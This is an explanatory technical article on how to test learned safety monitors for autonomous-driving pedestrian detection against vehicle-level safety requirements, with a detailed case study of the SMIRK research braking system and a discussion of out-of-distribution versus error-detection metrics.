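# Testing a learned safety monitor against the vehicle's safety requirements in autonomous driving

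## What a safety monitor does and what its test has to show

An autonomous car uses signals from cameras, radar and laser scanners to identify what is on the road and plan a path. Much of this relies on machine learning. For example, engineers train a neural network on labelled images until it detects most of the pedestrians in them, rather than writing detection rules by hand. Such a network can be wrong with high confidence, and developers cannot list in advance the images on which this will happen. Many designs therefore add a safety monitor, a component that observes the driving system at run time and raises an alarm, or triggers a safe reaction such as braking, when it estimates that danger is likely.

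Suppose a car is driving itself through a town at 30 km/h. A learned pedestrian detector draws a box around each person it finds in the camera images, and an emergency brake stops the car when a box lies in its path. If the detector misses a man stepping off the kerb, the brake receives no signal from it. The monitor can signal the brake separately and is meant to stop the car in such cases. SMIRK, an open-source research system for pedestrian braking, combines the same three kinds of component. The safety requirement is that the car as a whole must not hit pedestrians, and a test of the monitor has to connect that requirement to something an engineer can count.

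### The main channel, the monitor and the reaction

*Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (Törngren, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) splits the driving computer into two channels. The nominal channel does all the ordinary driving and is as complex as it needs to be. The simpler supervisor channel checks the nominal channel for critical errors. When it finds one, it takes control and carries out one of a few manoeuvres, such as making an emergency stop or pulling over to the side of the road. The aim is to reach a "minimal risk condition", a state that lowers the risk when the car cannot finish its trip.

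The idea extends the Simplex architecture, an older scheme from control engineering in which a simple, well-verified controller stands by to replace a high-performance one. Designers work out beforehand the range of states from which the simple controller can still recover, and the switch has to happen within that range. For the car in the town, this means an alarm is useful only if it comes while the car still has enough room to brake.

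Monitors appeal to safety engineers because they no longer have to prove the neural network right in every case. *TIGARS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020), a set of reports on assuring autonomous vehicles, recommends monitors as a way to reduce the trust that a machine-learning component needs. It also warns against assuming that two components fail independently. A monitor trained on the same images as the detector may well overlook the same pedestrians.

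Designers need to plan the vehicle's reaction to an alarm as carefully as the alarm itself. Törngren and colleagues note that stopping is a poor choice in a tunnel or in the fast lane of a motorway. Handing control to a human is hazardous when only a second or two remains. On a town street, hard braking is usually the best option, though a car following closely might hit the vehicle from behind.

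### What a monitor can observe

Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, sort monitors by where in the system they get their data. Some examine the detector's input. A common method is to train a second network to compress and rebuild ordinary road images. If it rebuilds a new image badly, that image is probably unlike the training data. But such a monitor has no information about the detector itself, which might handle an unusual image well and fail on a normal one.

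Other monitors compare the activations in the detector's hidden layers with patterns recorded during training. This gets closer to what the detector has learned, but researchers have not agreed on which layers to read. A monitor can also check the detector's outputs for implausible changes, such as a pedestrian who appears, vanishes and reappears in successive video frames. It can also compare the outputs with data from other sensors, such as a laser scan that shows a solid object where the detector reports empty road. Finally, a monitor can plan one path from the camera and another from a separate sensor, and treat a disagreement between them as a warning.

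Some of these checks are fixed rules. The classic one in driving is time-to-collision, the gap to an object divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. If the object is 20 m away and the gap is closing at 10 m/s, the time-to-collision is 2 seconds. A rule-based monitor might brake whenever that time drops below 1.5 seconds. Anyone can read such a rule and check it by hand. But time-to-collision assumes that the vehicle and the object keep their present speeds. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* that it can therefore underestimate the risk when one of them brakes or accelerates.

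The rule also needs the object's type as an input. In Ferreira and colleagues' example of emergency braking, a simple laser signal does not distinguish a pedestrian, for whom the car should stop, from a moving vehicle, for which it might only slow down. Stopping for every object would make the car of little use. Raw camera pixels contain enough information to tell pedestrians from vehicles, but nobody can write a braking rule in terms of pixels.

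A learned monitor is a safety monitor whose decision rule engineers have trained wholly or partly from data. It can pick up patterns that no one could write down, but it shares the detector's main weakness, which is that there is no written rule to inspect. Confidence in it therefore has to come largely from tests.

### Hazards, and the two standards that deal with them

What the tests should look for depends on what can go wrong with the car. A hazard here is a behaviour of the whole vehicle that can lead to harm, such as failing to brake for a pedestrian or braking hard for no reason.

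Carmakers find and rank hazards with a procedure called hazard analysis and risk assessment, which ISO (2018), the International Organization for Standardization, sets out in part 3 of its standard ISO 26262. Analysts first combine each hazard with an operating situation to form a hazardous event. The consultancy Kugler Maag gives the example of headlights that go out on a dark, winding country road. The analysts then rate the event on three scales:

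- severity, from S0 to S3, for how badly someone could be hurt;
- exposure, from E0 to E4 in the documentation of the software vendor No Magic, for how likely the car is to be in that situation;
- controllability, for whether the people involved could still avert the injury.

Together the ratings give an integrity level from A to D, with D setting the strictest requirements for development. Exposure describes how common the situation is, here a pedestrian in front of a moving car, not how often the detector fails. In a town centre, exposure is high, injuries can be severe, and a driverless car has nobody on board to brake. The same failure on a motorway closed to pedestrians would get a much lower exposure rating.

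ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a broken wire or a software bug that loses the brake command. It does not cover a detector that works as designed but still misses a pedestrian in a dark coat at dusk. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers that case, under the name "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. SOTIF is the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies, meaning incomplete specifications or components that don't perform well enough. The standard explicitly includes the insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms, and a later document, ISO/PAS 8800, is devoted to AI in road vehicles. Most of the problems a learned monitor is meant to catch are functional insufficiencies rather than malfunctions.

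ISO 21448 also describes how such a shortfall leads to harm. A triggering condition in the surroundings, such as low sun, activates a weakness in one component, which then produces a poor output. That output, alone or together with others, may contribute to hazardous behaviour of the vehicle. In one of the standard's examples, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes unnecessarily.

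This analysis holds for a particular operational design domain (ODD), the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the driving system is meant to work. For the example car, the ODD could be town streets with a 50 km/h limit, by day and night, without snow. The results go into a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for its stated use. Bloomfield and colleagues want a safety case to cover at least what the system is and where it will operate, how much trust it needs, whether it deserves that trust at first deployment, and whether it will continue to deserve it as conditions change. A monitor's test result is only one piece of evidence, and someone must still argue from "the monitor caught 90% of the dangerous moments in our data" to a claim about pedestrian safety.

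### Counting alarms

Figures like that 90% come from a tally. Testers divide a drive into moments, label each one as needing an alarm or not, and compare the labels with what the monitor did. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| | Alarm raised | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm needed | 90 | 10 (misses) | 100 |
| No alarm needed | 198 (false alarms) | 9,702 | 9,900 |

A miss is a case in which the monitor should have raised an alarm, by the test's own definition, and did not. A false alarm is one raised when, by the same definition, none was needed. Recall is the share of needed alarms that the monitor raised, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless moments that set it off, 198 out of 9,900, or 2%. (Papers on the detector itself use "false positive" for something else, a pedestrian who is not there.)

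If the monitor makes ten judgements a second, the table covers about 17 minutes of driving, and a false-alarm rate of two per cent means 198 false alarms in that time. They would probably come in bursts, so the car would make fewer than 198 needless stops, but passengers would not put up with it for long. Engineers use the term availability for the extent to which the vehicle can go on performing its driving task. A monitor that never lets the car move has no availability, even though its recall is perfect.

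Suppressing needless reactions can also be dangerous. In 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before, according to investigators' timings reported in Smart Cities Dive. Hard braking could still have made the impact less severe, but a function called "action suppression" cut in instead. Uber's engineers had added it to avoid unnecessary extreme manoeuvres, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*.

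### A model error is not the same as a hazard

Every number in the table depends on which 100 moments were labeled as needing an alarm. The easiest way to label them is to compare the detector's boxes with boxes that people have drawn by hand, and mark a moment as needing an alarm whenever the two disagree. This method counts model errors, which are outputs of the monitored model that differ from the correct ones. It assumes that every model error endangers somebody and that a correct output endangers nobody, and both assumptions can be false.

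If the detector overlooks a woman standing on the pavement 60 m ahead, it has made a model error. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025) argue that missing a pedestrian in a distant crowd matters less than missing one directly in front of the car, and they calculate a threshold distance. At 30 km/h, with 0.4 seconds of processing time and a slippery road, the threshold is 22 m: 4 m travelled before the brakes act, 12 m for braking, and 6 m for a margin and the length of the car ahead of its rear axle. The woman is not in the road and is well beyond 22 m, and the detector has more than four seconds of further images in which to find her before the car comes that close.

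Missing an object in a single image seldom matters, even at close range, because the software tracks objects over time. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), where the obstacle is a stopped car, the tracker loses the car after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. The effect of a failure also depends on place and speed. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) gives the detector the same probability of failure in different driving states. Failures reduced safety more on the open road than at intersections when speed was high, but less when it was low.

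Kaul and colleagues estimated how many perception errors are harmless. They ran three perception systems on two public driving datasets and calculated, for each car or truck that a system missed, how hard the vehicle would have had to brake to avoid it. For phantom objects, they calculated the speed lost to needless braking. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below their thresholds for a critical event. One system, BEVFusion, missed 3,865 cars in one dataset, and 919 of those would have required braking at 4 m/s² or more. Fewer than 919 were real dangers, since roughly 90% of the critical misses of cars in that dataset were off the vehicle's path. The study covers only cars and trucks, so its percentages do not apply to pedestrians, and Kaul and colleagues state that their method is for screening errors and not for certifying safety. Still, a test that treats all errors alike would mostly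 measure errors that don't matter for safety. *EPSM* (2025) also warns that perception systems with high scores can still make the misdetections that lead to severe accidents.

The other half of the assumption failed in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. A driverless Waymo car was passing a line of stopped vehicles near an elementary school at 17 mph when a nine-year-old ran out between two of them. The car braked but hit her, and she reported minor injuries, according to preliminary findings in the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). Waymo says in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the system detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and slowed the car to under 6 mph before contact.

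If that account is right, the detector made no error, and the car had too little distance to stop. A car at 17 mph that reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s² needs almost 6 m to stop, so it will hit anyone who steps out closer than that, however good its detector. In that case, the hazard came from the earlier choice of speed beside a row of vehicles that could hide a child. *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, opens an investigation into that choice and whether the car exercised appropriate caution so close to a school at drop-off time.

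A test with labels taken from the detector would score both cases incorrectly. If the monitor raised no alarm, the test would count that as a miss for the woman on the pavement and as correct in the seconds before the child was hit.

The effect on the figures can be large. Suppose the 100 moments in the table are all detector errors, and in only 20 of them was the overlooked pedestrian close enough to the car and its path to be in danger. The monitor caught half of the dangerous errors if its ten misses all fall among those 20, and all of them if none do. The table's recall is 90% either way. Moments like those in Santa Monica are not among the 100.

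## A worked case: from a braking requirement to a monitor's test

An outsider can trace the test of a monitor in SMIRK, the research system for pedestrian braking, back to the vehicle's safety requirement because its developers have published the code, images, requirements, test results and the argument that connects them. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes the work, which took a group of Swedish companies and research organisations two years. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, ESI Pro-SiVIC, and RISE, the research institute responsible for the code, tells users never to run it in a real vehicle.

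The developers kept the operational design domain as small as they could. The car drives on a single-lane country road at up to 70 km/h, in clear daylight, with no other traffic. There is at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h. A human driver is at the wheel throughout. Under these conditions, SMIRK must start emergency braking if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.

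### How SMIRK decides to brake

A radar tracks objects ahead, and the software calculates the time-to-collision for each one. When that time falls below 4 seconds, the software sends the latest camera image to the pedestrian detector, a small version of the YOLOv5 neural network. If the detector finds a pedestrian, the image goes on to the monitor, which Borg and colleagues call a safety cage.

SMIRK's monitor checks each detection in two ways. The first check uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds images. It was trained on pictures of pedestrians, so it should rebuild a pedestrian well and most other things badly. The software calculates the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt pictures, and rejects the detection if that difference is above 0.004. The second check applies rules to reject physically impossible detections, such as a flying pedestrian.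 The car brakes only if the detection passes both checks.

An alarm from SMIRK's monitor cancels braking, whereas an alarm from the town car's monitor triggers it. If SMIRK's detector fails to detect a pedestrian, the image never reaches the monitor, so the monitor cannot correct the error. The effects of the monitor's own errors are also reversed. A miss lets the car brake for something that is not a pedestrian, and a false alarm leaves a real pedestrian without automatic braking.

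### Splitting the requirement in two

The developers identified two hazards in a hazard analysis workshop. If SMIRK misses a pedestrian, the severity is very high, but so is controllability, because the driver can still brake. If SMIRK brakes for no reason, which they call ghost braking, the severity is high and controllability is very low, because the driver cannot counteract it. Borg and colleagues report no exposure rating for either hazard. An earlier paper from the project, *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021), treats ghost braking as the main hazard because it might cause a rear-end collision. But SMIRK's design domain has no other traffic, so none of its tests includes a following car.

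To get from hazards to something testable, the developers followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York that Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) set out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. It has six stages:

- scoping, where engineers decide which of the vehicle's safety requirements fall to the machine-learning component;
- turning those into requirements on the model;
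- collecting data that fits the requirements;
- training the model;
- verifying it on data that played no part in training;
- putting it into the full system and testing that.

Each stage ends in a written argument backed by evidence, and a complete safety case contains 34 documents or other items.

The second stage matters most here. Hawkins and colleagues point out that engineers generally cannot measure risk directly on a model, only things like the number of correct detections in a test set. Somebody therefore has to translate the safety requirement into model terms and check the translation. Hawkins and colleagues list two common ways to do this check. Experts can review the documents, or engineers can simulate a system that obeys the translated requirements and see what happens.

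SMIRK's developers translated "if and only if" into two requirements. SYS-ML-REQ1 covers the "if" by requiring the system to identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios when the time-to-collision is under 4 seconds. SYS-ML-REQ2 covers the "only if" by requiring the system to reject false positives that do not resemble the training data. The monitor exists to meet SYS-ML-REQ2. The developers checked the translation in a formal inspection, where people from the partner organisations went through the requirements document and discussed every problem they found.

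### Where the numbers came from

No neural network finds every pedestrian in every image, so the developers also needed numerical targets. They adapted several from *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020), which works through a similar derivation for a self-driving car on British roads. Gauerhof and colleagues start from the requirement that the car must stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. They assume that people cross only at crossings, and that anyone within a metre of one intends to cross.

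From this, Gauerhof and colleagues conclude that the detector must find pedestrians when the car is 50 m away. They reason that comfortable braking on a damp road slows a car by about 20 km/h every second, so a car at 60 km/h needs around 50 m to stop. Those figures give a stopping distance of 25 m. The car would travel 50 m in three seconds if it didn't brake. The extra 25 m could serve as an allowance for reaction time, but they don't mention one.

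They also require that the detector miss a pedestrian in at most one of every five video frames and place each pedestrian within 50 cm of the true position. Their requirements do not cover unnecessary stops. They compared a trained detector and a public set of driving videos with these requirements, and neither met them. Most pedestrians in the videos were much closer than 50 m, and the detector's average miss rate was 29% for pedestrians more than 50 pixels tall and 47% for those between 50 and 75 pixels.

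For false positives and false negatives, SMIRK's developers cite *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2019), which presents a framework for comparing monitors. The main targets all apply to objects with a time-to-collision under 4 seconds and have the following origins.

| Target | Origin |
|---|---|
| Identify pedestrians within 80 m with 93% accuracy | An example in Hawkins and colleagues |
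| Miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 m | Inspired by Henriksson and colleagues, who do not give this value |
| At most 0.1% false positives per image within 80 m | Inspired by Henriksson and colleagues, who do not give this value |
| In 99% of five-image sequences, miss a pedestrian within 80 m at most once | Gauerhof and colleagues for one in five; no source for 99% |
| Place pedestrians within 50 cm of their true position | Gauerhof and colleagues |

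Hawkins and colleagues give the 93% only as an illustration and say that their examples are for clarification. Borg and colleagues report that they validated the 93% for SMIRK, first in a feasibility analysis and then in system tests. The 7% may just be the remainder after subtracting 93% from 100%. Henriksson and colleagues propose measures, such as the share of unusual images a monitor catches when it wrongly rejects 5% of ordinary ones, but they set no limits for a brake.

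The 4-second threshold comes from PeVi, an earlier pedestrian detection system whose design SMIRK follows. PeVi did not brake the car, but Borg and colleagues say they confirmed the value by calculating braking distances at different speeds. They don't explain the 80 m, but a car at 70 km/h covers 78 m in 4 seconds, so the two figures agree for a stationary pedestrian. If the pedestrian runs towards the car at nearly 15 km/h, 4 seconds corresponds to about 94 m, which is outside the range of the numerical targets.

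The rule about five images covers a longer time in SMIRK than in the work it came from. Gauerhof and colleagues justify it for a camera that takes 30 images a second, arguing that the next component ignores a change lasting a single frame. SMIRK's camera takes 10 a second, so five images span half a second instead of a sixth, and a car at 70 km/h travels almost 10 m in that half second.

### The test images and the monitor's threshold

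The developers generated their images in the simulator, and the images are public as RISE's *smirk and moresmirk datasets*. Eight human figures each go through 616 scenarios, for a total of 4,928. The figures cross the road from either side at four speeds, seven angles and ten distances, or move along it towards or away from the car. Another 100 scenarios show a sphere, cube, cone, pyramid or cylinder instead of a pedestrian, and each shape crosses the road 20 times.

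The developers divided the figures and shapes among three sets of data, so that no figure appears in more than one.

| Set | Human figures | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Man in casual clothes, woman in business casual, man in business clothes | Cylinder |
| Internal test | Woman in casual clothes, man in business casual | Sphere, cone |
| Verification | Woman in business clothes, child, male construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

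A separate team ran the tests on the verification images, which the people who trained the models had not used.

The developers first gave the autoencoder the whole image. That worked for big changes such as nightfall or heavy fog, and Henriksson and colleagues had earlier used a similar network to separate images of a sunny motorway from foggy and urban ones without error. But a cube on the road takes up only a small part of the image, so it hardly changed the rebuilding error. The developers then cropped each image to the detector's box and stretched the crop to a standard shape, which worked better.

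The threshold of 0.004, set on part of the development data, is roughly the value at which the autoencoder rejects as many images as there were outliers in that data. This fixes how many images the monitor rejects, but does not account for how much worse it might be to reject a pedestrian than to accept a cylinder. *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems* (2023) describes a monitor designed around estimated risk instead, though that estimate assumes unusual cases are as common in the data as on the road.

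The developers switched the autoencoder off for objects less than 10 m away because it could not reliably tell cylinders from pedestrians at close range. They attribute this to a shortage of close-up training images. They also adopted the rule "once an anomaly, always an anomaly", which means that once the monitor rejects an object, it keeps rejecting it, whatever later images contain. They could do this because each scenario has only one object.

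### Results on single images

The results on the verification images show what the monitor adds and what it costs.

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

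The detector alone produced too many false positives. Adding the monitor cut the number within 80 m from 330 to 23, and the monitor rejected every cube and pyramid that the detector had mistaken for a pedestrian. The remaining 23 were real people. SMIRK's tests count a detection as a false positive if the overlap between the detector's box and the correct box is less than half of the total area they cover. A loose box around a distant child therefore counts as an error, even though braking would be right, as Borg and colleagues note.

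The monitor increased the number of images with a missed pedestrian within 50 m from 165 to 2,927. For every false positive it removed within 80 m, it also discarded nine correct pedestrian detections.

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK met all its requirements, but whether it met the one for five-image sequences depends on which of two limits is applied. The requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of sequences, while the results give the limit as 3%. SMIRK with its monitor scored 2.3%, so it meets the 3% limit but not the original 1%. The detector alone meets both limits.

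Borg and colleagues report that 2,546 of the 2,762 extra misses were images of men, and the construction worker is the only man in the verification set. The monitor added 13 misses for the woman and 203 for the child. All three pedestrians went through the same scenarios, so about a third of the 87,000 images of pedestrians within 50 m, or 29,000, should show the worker. On that estimate, SMIRK missed him in about 9% of close images, which is more than the 7% it was allowed, even though the overall figure was 3.2%.

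Borg and colleagues call children "the most troublesome slice" and show that SMIRK met its limits for them, but they do not do the same calculation for the worker. His clothes probably explain the result. The developers trained the autoencoder on three people in casual and office clothes and set its threshold using the same three. A man in work clothes does not resemble that training data, so in a sense the monitor did what SYS-ML-REQ2 requires.

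In *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, Henriksson and Berger found a similar trade-off with real road images and a different kind of monitor. Rejecting doubtful outputs greatly reduced the error rate but left less of each image with a usable result.

### Results in the full braking system

The developers then ran the complete system in the simulator. Testing every combination of their values for distance, speed, angle and appearance would have required 2,430 scenarios with pedestrians and 324 with shapes. They chose 25 pedestrian scenarios and 13 shape scenarios so that every pair of values occurred together at least once, then repeated all 38 with random changes of up to 10%.

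SMIRK never braked for a shape. In the 25 pedestrian scenarios, it always began to brake as soon as the time-to-collision fell below 4 seconds, and it avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, a pedestrian 20 m away ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, and the car had barely slowed when it hit her. In the second, the pedestrian started 15 m ahead, and the car slowed from 11 m/s to 3 m/s before it hit her. Both scenarios count as passes because the test only requires SMIRK to start braking.

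Four of the 25 scenarios feature the construction worker, and SMIRK braked in all four. That is weak evidence against a problem that affects roughly one in eleven close images of him. The model tests revealed the problem only because they included tens of thousands of such images.

The system tests also provide little evidence about whether the 7% limit is safe, because the detector and monitor together missed 3.2% of close pedestrians, less than half the limit. To find out whether 7% is tolerable, SMIRK's developers would have had to simulate a system that misses that many and count the collisions. This is the second check that Hawkins and colleagues describe, and the developers relied on the first.

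### Weak links in the derivation

The choice of a monitor that can only cancel braking depends on having a driver who can take over. Borg and colleagues argue that when the monitor rejects an image, the acceptable response is to leave control to the driver without braking. The high controllability rating for missed pedestrians also relies on the driver. In a driverless car, controllability would be low for both hazards because nobody could step in, and a monitor that gives up nine correct detections to remove one false positive would be very hard to defend. A developer who moved SMIRK's monitor into such a car would have to redo the derivation, starting with the hazard analysis.

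The rule that a rejected object stays rejected makes this worse. A detector that misses a pedestrian in one image can find her in the next, and Gauerhof and colleagues allow one miss in five because a single missed frame does no harm. But if SMIRK's monitor wrongly rejects the first image of a pedestrian, the car will not brake for her at all, yet the test counts only one missed image at that point.

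SYS-ML-REQ2 replaces "is not a pedestrian" with "does not resemble the training data". These properties differ, so the monitor can go wrong in both directions. The construction worker is a pedestrian who does not resemble the training data. A shop dummy at the roadside would resemble the training data without being a pedestrian, and SYS-ML-REQ2 does not require the monitor to reject it. There is a wider dispute about whether detecting unusual inputs is a sensible goal at all. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), two of whom also worked on AMLAS, say such detectors can support a safety argument but list a number of caveats for engineers who use them.

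The two model requirements omit part of the original "only if", namely that SMIRK should not brake for a pedestrian who is in no danger, such as someone walking along the verge. The system tests do not cover this either, because the developers chose each of the 25 pedestrian scenarios so that the car would hit the pedestrian unless it braked. The developers also treat any collision less than 4 seconds away as imminent. In 19 of the 25 scenarios the car never came within 16 m of the pedestrian, which suggests that it could often have braked later or more gently.

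Borg and colleagues give an animal and a traffic cone as examples of things that might cause ghost braking, but the tests contain no animals, and the closest object to a traffic cone is a plain geometric cone. On a real country road, the detector would also encounter signposts, bins, bushes and shadows. The monitor's perfect score on shapes shows only that it can distinguish a person from simple shapes, such as a cube, in an otherwise empty landscape.

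Borg and colleagues write that nothing appears in their scenarios unless they put it there, so the range of non-pedestrian objects is very limited, and that nobody yet knows how to specify such examples for simulated data. They gave every pedestrian the same radar signature and every shape a simple spherical one, and they accept that more realistic signatures might have changed the results. They have not systematically examined how the safety case would carry over to a real vehicle, or how it would change if other driver-assistance systems were included. They therefore conclude only that the evidence is sufficient for the machine-learning part of SMIRK within its small design domain. RISE adds that the safety case assumes compliance with ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctions.

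### The choices behind any such test

Others could find SMIRK's faults because its developers published enough about it, and those faults don't make it a bad piece of work. Anyone who derives a monitor's test from a vehicle requirement will face the same decisions its developers did.

Developers have to decide which events to count when they test a monitor. SMIRK's developers counted images, so a loose bounding box around a child counts as an error, a collision after late braking counts as a pass, and a pedestrian for whom the car never brakes counts as a few missed frames. If they had counted encounters with pedestrians, or collisions, the monitor would have looked different.

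They also have to choose the conditions, meaning the roads, people and objects. An average over those conditions can hide a group for whom the system fails, as it did with the construction worker.

The test also needs a time limit. SMIRK's 4 seconds came from a system that did not brake, and its five-image rule came from a camera with three times the frame rate. Both were reasonable for the original systems, but a time limit depends on the car's speed, the strength of its brakes and how the rest of the software handles a late or missing detection.

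Finally, the developers have to say how often a failure is acceptable, and SMIRK's percentages are not enough for that. About 96% of the verification images within 80 m contain a pedestrian. The detector alone mistook a shape for a pedestrian in roughly 5% of the images without one, but those images are so few that the result was only 0.21% false positives per image. On a real road, most of what the radar picks up would not be a pedestrian, so the same detector would produce a much higher figure. To convert any of these percentages into ghost brakings or missed pedestrians per thousand hours of driving, the developers would need to know how often the car meets each situation, which SMIRK's derivation does not estimate.

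## View one: count the errors and unusual inputs it catches

Most researchers test learned monitors without a vehicle. They run the detector and the monitor on labelled images and count how often the monitor raised an alarm when it should have. SMIRK's developers did the same with their verification images before they tested the complete braking system.

Such a test needs no car, track or driver, so it can start long before there is a vehicle. Anyone with the same images and code can repeat it, and researchers can use those images to compare monitors. It also suits suppliers, because a company that sells monitors to several carmakers may not know how hard each car brakes or what other sensors it carries. Hodge and colleagues describe how engineers derive separate safety requirements for each machine-learning component from those for the whole system, and a carmaker can hold a supplier to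 the component's requirements. The test also rules out bad monitors early, since good brakes cannot make up for a monitor that cannot tell the images on which the detector fails from the rest.

### From a score to an alarm

A learned monitor usually gives each image a score, and a higher score means something is more likely to be wrong. Engineers choose a threshold, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches it.

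Suppose a detector gets four images out of nine wrong. The monitor scores those four images 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the other five 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.55 catches three of the four errors and causes one false alarm. A threshold of 0.3 catches all four but causes three false alarms.

Researchers compare monitors before choosing a threshold by plotting recall against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. The area under this curve is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen error has a higher score than a randomly chosen correct output. In the example, the error has the higher score in 16 of the 20 such pairs, so the AUROC is 0.8. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect monitor would reach 1.

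Another common measure is the false positive rate at 95% recall. Testers lower the threshold until the monitor catches 95% of the errors, then calculate the share of correct outputs it rejects. With only four errors, the monitor has to catch all four to reach 95%, and it then rejects three of the five correct outputs, or 60%. This is hard to tell from its AUROC of 0.8. A single error with a low score is enough to make the rate this high, and in emergency braking that error could involve a pedestrian.

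Recall and the false positive rate don't depend on how common errors are. In the first section's invented tally of 10,000 moments, recall was 90%, the false positive rate was 2%, and 31% of the alarms were needed. If moments that needed an alarm were ten times rarer, recall and the false positive rate could stay the same, but only about 4% of the alarms would be needed. For rare cases, *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) points to the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of alarms that were needed. But that area depends on how common errors are in the test set, which may be very different from how common they are on the road.

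### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

All these measures need a label for each image that says whether the monitor should have raised an alarm. Many researchers want an alarm for every out-of-distribution (OOD) input, meaning one unlike the data on which the model was trained. Others want an alarm whenever the model is wrong. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, call this "out-of-model-scope" (OMS) detection. They define the scope of a model f as the set of inputs on which it is correct:

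D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

Here f(x) is the model's output for the input x, and Ω(x) is the correct answer. A perfect OMS monitor accepts every input in this set and rejects all others. The set is the scope of one model, so it changes when the detector is retrained. The labels in an OOD test, by contrast, depend only on the task and the training data.

In OOD testing, researchers assume that a model works well on inputs like its training data and badly on others. They build a test by adding three main kinds of images to ordinary ones. Some show objects the model never learned to recognise. In an example from Ferreira and colleagues, a dog crosses in front of a car whose software has no category for dogs. Other images show familiar objects in changed conditions, such as blur or strong light. The rest are adversarial attacks, which are images altered slightly to fool the model.

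Guérin and colleagues object that there is no clear point at which an input becomes "unusual". When they brightened a public set of small photographs in three steps, a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. The images already look different after the first step, but the network still gets 80% of them right.

They also measured how far the two goals diverge. They combined each of three public image collections with nine sets of unusual images, which gave 27 datasets, and ran two networks on each. They then simulated a perfect OOD detector, one that rejects every unusual image and accepts every ordinary one, and checked how many of the network's errors it caught. Even when the unusual images showed unknown kinds of object, which the network is bound to get wrong, the detector missed more than 7% of all errors in most cases. It did worse with changed conditions and adversarial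 attacks, where it also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

The share of errors that an OOD detector catches depends heavily on the mix of test images. Suppose a network gets 7% of ordinary images and all images of unknown objects wrong. On a test with 10,000 images of each kind, a perfect OOD detector catches 10,000 errors and misses 700, a recall of 93%. If only one image in a hundred shows an unknown object, which is probably closer to normal driving, the same detector catches about 13% of the errors, because the rest occur on ordinary images.

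Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors and found that the rankings for catching errors and for catching unusual inputs differed. Outside-the-Box, which rejects an image when the network's internal values fall outside the range recorded in training, had the highest recall for errors but not for unusual inputs. A buyer who chose a monitor by how well it caught unusual inputs could miss the one that caught the most errors. The experiments used small images with one object each, so their percentages don't carry over to pedestrian detection, but SMIRK also showed a mismatch between unusual inputs and errors. Its monitor treated the construction worker as an unusual input, though the detector had nearly always found him.

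### Choosing a threshold for threats nobody has listed

A high AUROC shows that a good threshold exists, but engineers still have to find it. They can tune it only on examples they have, while the monitor is supposed to deal with things nobody foresaw. (For the same reason, nobody can measure a detection rate for truly unknown inputs.)

Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, tested how much this matters. They exposed 24 combinations of dataset, network and monitor to nine threats, one at a time. For each threat, they tuned the threshold on four sets of images: ordinary images alone, ordinary images plus that threat, ordinary images plus the other eight threats, and ordinary images plus all nine. They ran every test under two definitions of the "best" threshold, which gave 1,728 outcomes.

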